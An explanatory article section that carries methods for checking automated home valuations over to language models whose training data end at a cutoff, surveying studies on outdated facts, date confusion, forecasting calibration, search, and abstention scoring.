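DelPrete's October analysis shows how easily that amount can look small. He estimated that Zillow would lose $7 million selling its Phoenix listings, and predicted that the loss would not stop the company. A 6% error on every home Zillow owned or was about to buy would have cost more than 60 times as much.

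## Applying the same checks to language models after their training data end

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from text that ends at a training cutoff. If a company changes its chief executive after that date, the model may keep naming the old one just as fluently and confidently. An AVM has the same problem when its estimates don't reflect a fall in prices.

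Users of language models usually have less information about reliability than AVM users, who often get an FSD or a confidence score. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists the technical reports for more than 20 major models released after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. None of the reports compares the model's confidence with its accuracy.

A model's cutoff date is uncertain. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the cutoff its developer states, so it is safer for testers to use the release date instead. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. Some models also gave too early a date for their own cutoff while inventing events from long after it.

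### Changed facts, new events and the wrong date

A changed fact is a case of concept drift, since the same question now has a different answer. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues report that Llama 2, whose cutoff they put at September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Josh Shapiro held the office.

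A model asked about a new event has no old answer to repeat. It can guess, decline to answer or wrongly deny that the event happened. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check academic citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected about 60% of genuine recent papers. A Pro-tier model from the same company with a comparable cutoff did much better, apparently because its later training differed, for example in how it was trained to admit not knowing.

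A model can also misjudge today's date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They asked models for the current year and had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" to see whether the next verb was in the past tense. In 13 models without chat training, the switch from past to future tense came within about 10 months of the training cutoff on average. Giving chat models a different year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of tests, but the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%.

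### When the new fact is in the training data

Retraining on newer text doesn't always fix outdated answers. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which province various old addresses were in. When the question mentioned the reorganization, 20 models gave the new province for at least half of the addresses. When it didn't, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for 11% of addresses or fewer, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52%.

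Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised this share to 100% for six models. Putting today's date in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) helped much less. When they didn't reason before answering, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. When they did reason first and the question included an "as of" date, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

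Phan and Nguyen designed the comparison of date positions after seeing their first results, and it used single runs on 80 addresses. An address that names an abolished district may lead a model to answer from the old map. Adding a date also made two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, assign some places whose province had not changed to a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on such places by about 20 points. A company that adds dates to its prompts should therefore test its model on facts that have stayed the same as well as those that have changed.

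### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) introduced Daily Oracle, which turns each day's news into questions about what will happen. They tested models on 31,510 questions from 2020 to 2024. Average accuracy fell from 65% to 51% on true-or-false questions and from 58% to 52% on multiple-choice ones. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year afterwards, but its true-or-false accuracy fell more slowly after the cutoff than before. Accuracy in these models, which are now old, usually began to fall before the cutoff, perhaps because the training data contained less text about the most recent months.

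A model might score worse on questions from after its training cutoff because those questions are harder. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked this with forecasting questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. Scores are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204, although the prompt told both to use only information from before 2023. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 0.21, so DeepSeek's lead on the earlier questions probably came from having seen the outcomes.

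*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found no such loss on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.211 on questions that resolved before its cutoff and 0.183 on those that resolved after it (lower is better). After the cutoff, it did only slightly better than a forecaster who gives every question the same probability, based on how often the answer was yes. Many of the questions may have been too obscure for the model to remember their outcomes even from before its cutoff, which would have left it little accuracy to lose.

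### Calibration after the cutoff

A model can become less accurate and stay well calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Multiple-choice questions asked which technical approach would produce an advance, and yes-or-no questions asked whether it would happen by a given date. The table covers a random subset of 500 advances. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, and the last column covers only advances that did happen.

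| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy, before → after cutoff | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% → 82% | 4.0 → 4.1 | 10.9 → 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% → 72% | 7.4 → 4.0 | 40.1 → 44.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% → 57% | 25.2 → 33.2 | 21.5 → 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 lost essentially no calibration on the multiple-choice questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved. DeepSeek R1 was already overconfident and became more so. The yes-or-no results got worse for all three models, but GPT-5.4's figures after the cutoff come from only 123 advances.

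In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), five models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved after the models' training cutoffs. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Nel didn't test questions resolved before the cutoffs, so the models may have been just as overconfident on those.

Some of Nel's other figures are doubtful. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. If those numbers were its real probabilities of "yes", it could hardly have been right 65% of the time, as Nel reports, because only 40% of the answers were "yes". It was probably reporting its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so its published calibration error of 39.5 points is probably much too high.

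### How much search and documents help

Web search gives a model access to text published after its training cutoff. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, it raised GPT-5.4's multiple-choice accuracy on advances after the cutoff from 82% to 92% and halved its calibration error to 2.0 points. On yes-or-no questions about real advances, the calibration error fell from 15.2 to 3.9 points.

The researchers also altered the claims so that the correct answer was no. On these, search raised the calibration error from 21.1 to 52.7 points. For one question, they took a real finding about metal catalysts and added the condition that the particles be smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4 found the original paper, overlooked the condition and answered yes. Across true and altered claims combined, search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy after the cutoff only from 53% to 55%.

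In the Daily Oracle tests, giving models recent news articles often improved their accuracy, but it still declined over time. Even when Dai and colleagues supplied the article containing the answer, accuracy reached only about 90%, and most models still did worse on later questions. They attribute the decline to outdated representations inside the models. But in late 2024 they also changed the models that wrote the questions, which could explain part of the most recent decline.

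Document collections often contain old pages alongside new ones. Phan and Nguyen gave seven small models, none of which had learned of the Vietnamese reform, a passage from after it. Between 2% and 19% of their answers were outdated. Adding a passage from before the reform raised the share to between 14% and 30%, and labelling each passage with its date lowered it by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that had learned of the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time, but most of them were probably also much larger. A company using small models should therefore remove superseded documents instead of relying on date labels.

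### Dated questions as delayed outcomes

Testers can check a language model's confidence using questions whose answers have known dates, much as they use sale prices to check an AVM's. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes nobody knew when the models answered. A tester saves each probability and scores it after the event, so the check has an outcome delay, as with an iBuyer's resale forecasts.

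The delay can be much shorter for changed facts, because a tester can look up the new answer as soon as the change takes effect. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes such a test for German law. The method is to find provisions that changed in substance after a model's cutoff and write a case for each in which applying the old version gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a company checks a fresh sample of 100 answers each month, all given with 90% confidence. The model was right 90% of the time at its cutoff, and 2% of the facts change each month. After two months, about 14 answers are wrong instead of 10, an increase that could easily be due to chance. After six months, about 21 are wrong. A CUSUM chart of the monthly error rate would detect the change sooner than separate monthly tests.

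The sample should come from questions that users ask. People may be more likely to ask about things that have recently changed, so a random sample of facts could overstate the model's accuracy on their questions, much as testing valuations on all homes understates the errors on the homes an iBuyer buys. One reform can also make thousands of addresses wrong at once, so the errors aren't independent.

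### Choosing which answers to check

A language model's confidence is a poor guide to which facts have changed. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models on 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners. They measured how often a method scored a changed fact higher than an unchanged one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Methods based on the model's uncertainty, consistency or likely correctness averaged 49% to 56%.

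A simple formula that ignores the model did better. If a post changed hands r times a year before the cutoff, and t years have passed since, then

chance that it has changed = 1 − e^(−r × t)

If a coaching job changes hands every two years on average, the chance that the coach has changed is 63% two years after the training cutoff. For a post that changes every ten years, the chance is 18%. Among facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula used for these estimates gave a fact that later changed a higher chance than one that didn't 71% of the time.

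Elbadry and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognize changed facts. The probe scored 80% to 93%. They then simulated checking only the 20% of answers that each method ranked most doubtful.

| Ranking method | Share of outdated answers found by checking 20% |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on changed facts | 63% |
| How often the fact used to change | 49% |
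| Uncertainty about the first word of the answer | 45% |
| Probe trained on whether answers were correct | 29% |

Someone has to know which facts have changed before they can train the probe, so the probe doesn't remove the outcome delay. The researchers tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and left open whether a probe would work for later periods. The probe also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have, though they can still use the formula.

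### Comparing memory with retrieved text

A company can ask a model the same question twice, once without documents and once with recent ones. As in an appraiser's reconciliation, a disagreement is a reason to check. If the share of disagreements rises across many questions, that would suggest that the model's training data are out of date or that the search results have become worse. Agreement is weak evidence that the answer is current if the documents are also old, or if the model tends to repeat its first answer regardless of the documents. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), models revise their forecasts too little and inconsistently when given evidence from after their cutoff.

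Asking several models is less useful for recent events. In the Polymarket test, the average correlation between models' errors rose from 0.42 on earlier questions to 0.62 on later ones. Li, Li and Cong found that the rise came mainly from the Claude models, which gave similarly cautious probabilities.

### Scoring abstention

A risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate at each share of questions answered, also works for language models. Unlike the Daily Oracle scores, it doesn't count a refusal as a wrong answer. Mixtral 8x7B scored 36% on true-or-false questions in 2024, worse than guessing, but it refused between 14% and 28% of questions when it had no documents. If it refused 28% of the true-or-false questions, it got half of the rest right.

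The curve should use questions from after the cutoff, because a confidence threshold that worked on older facts may let through the outdated answers the model gives most confidently. It should also include questions the model ought to answer, or a model that refuses to answer anything about recent events will look safe.

### What language models lack

Most homes that an iBuyer buys eventually sell, so it can compare its valuations with sale prices, but a company that runs a language model never learns whether most of the model's answers were right. A user who receives an outdated tax deadline may discover the mistake months later and never report it. Complaints are a poor sample, because they leave out everyone who didn't notice. The company can pay people to check a random sample of answers, but it still won't know the error rate for rare topics.

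A language model's answer also can't be checked against a single figure, as a home valuation can be checked against a sale price. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning on, Claude Opus 5.5 named both the old and the new Vietnamese province in 96% of its answers to one set of questions, almost always with the old one first. A program that reads only the first name would mark these answers as outdated, while a person might find them helpful. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on the scoring rule.

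Most of a language model's errors, such as naming the wrong governor, are neither too high nor too low, so a tester can't use the median signed error. Questions about numbers and dates are an exception. For scientific advances after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 predicted publication dates that were 9.5 months too late on average, and a tester could track that error in the same way as an AVM's residuals.
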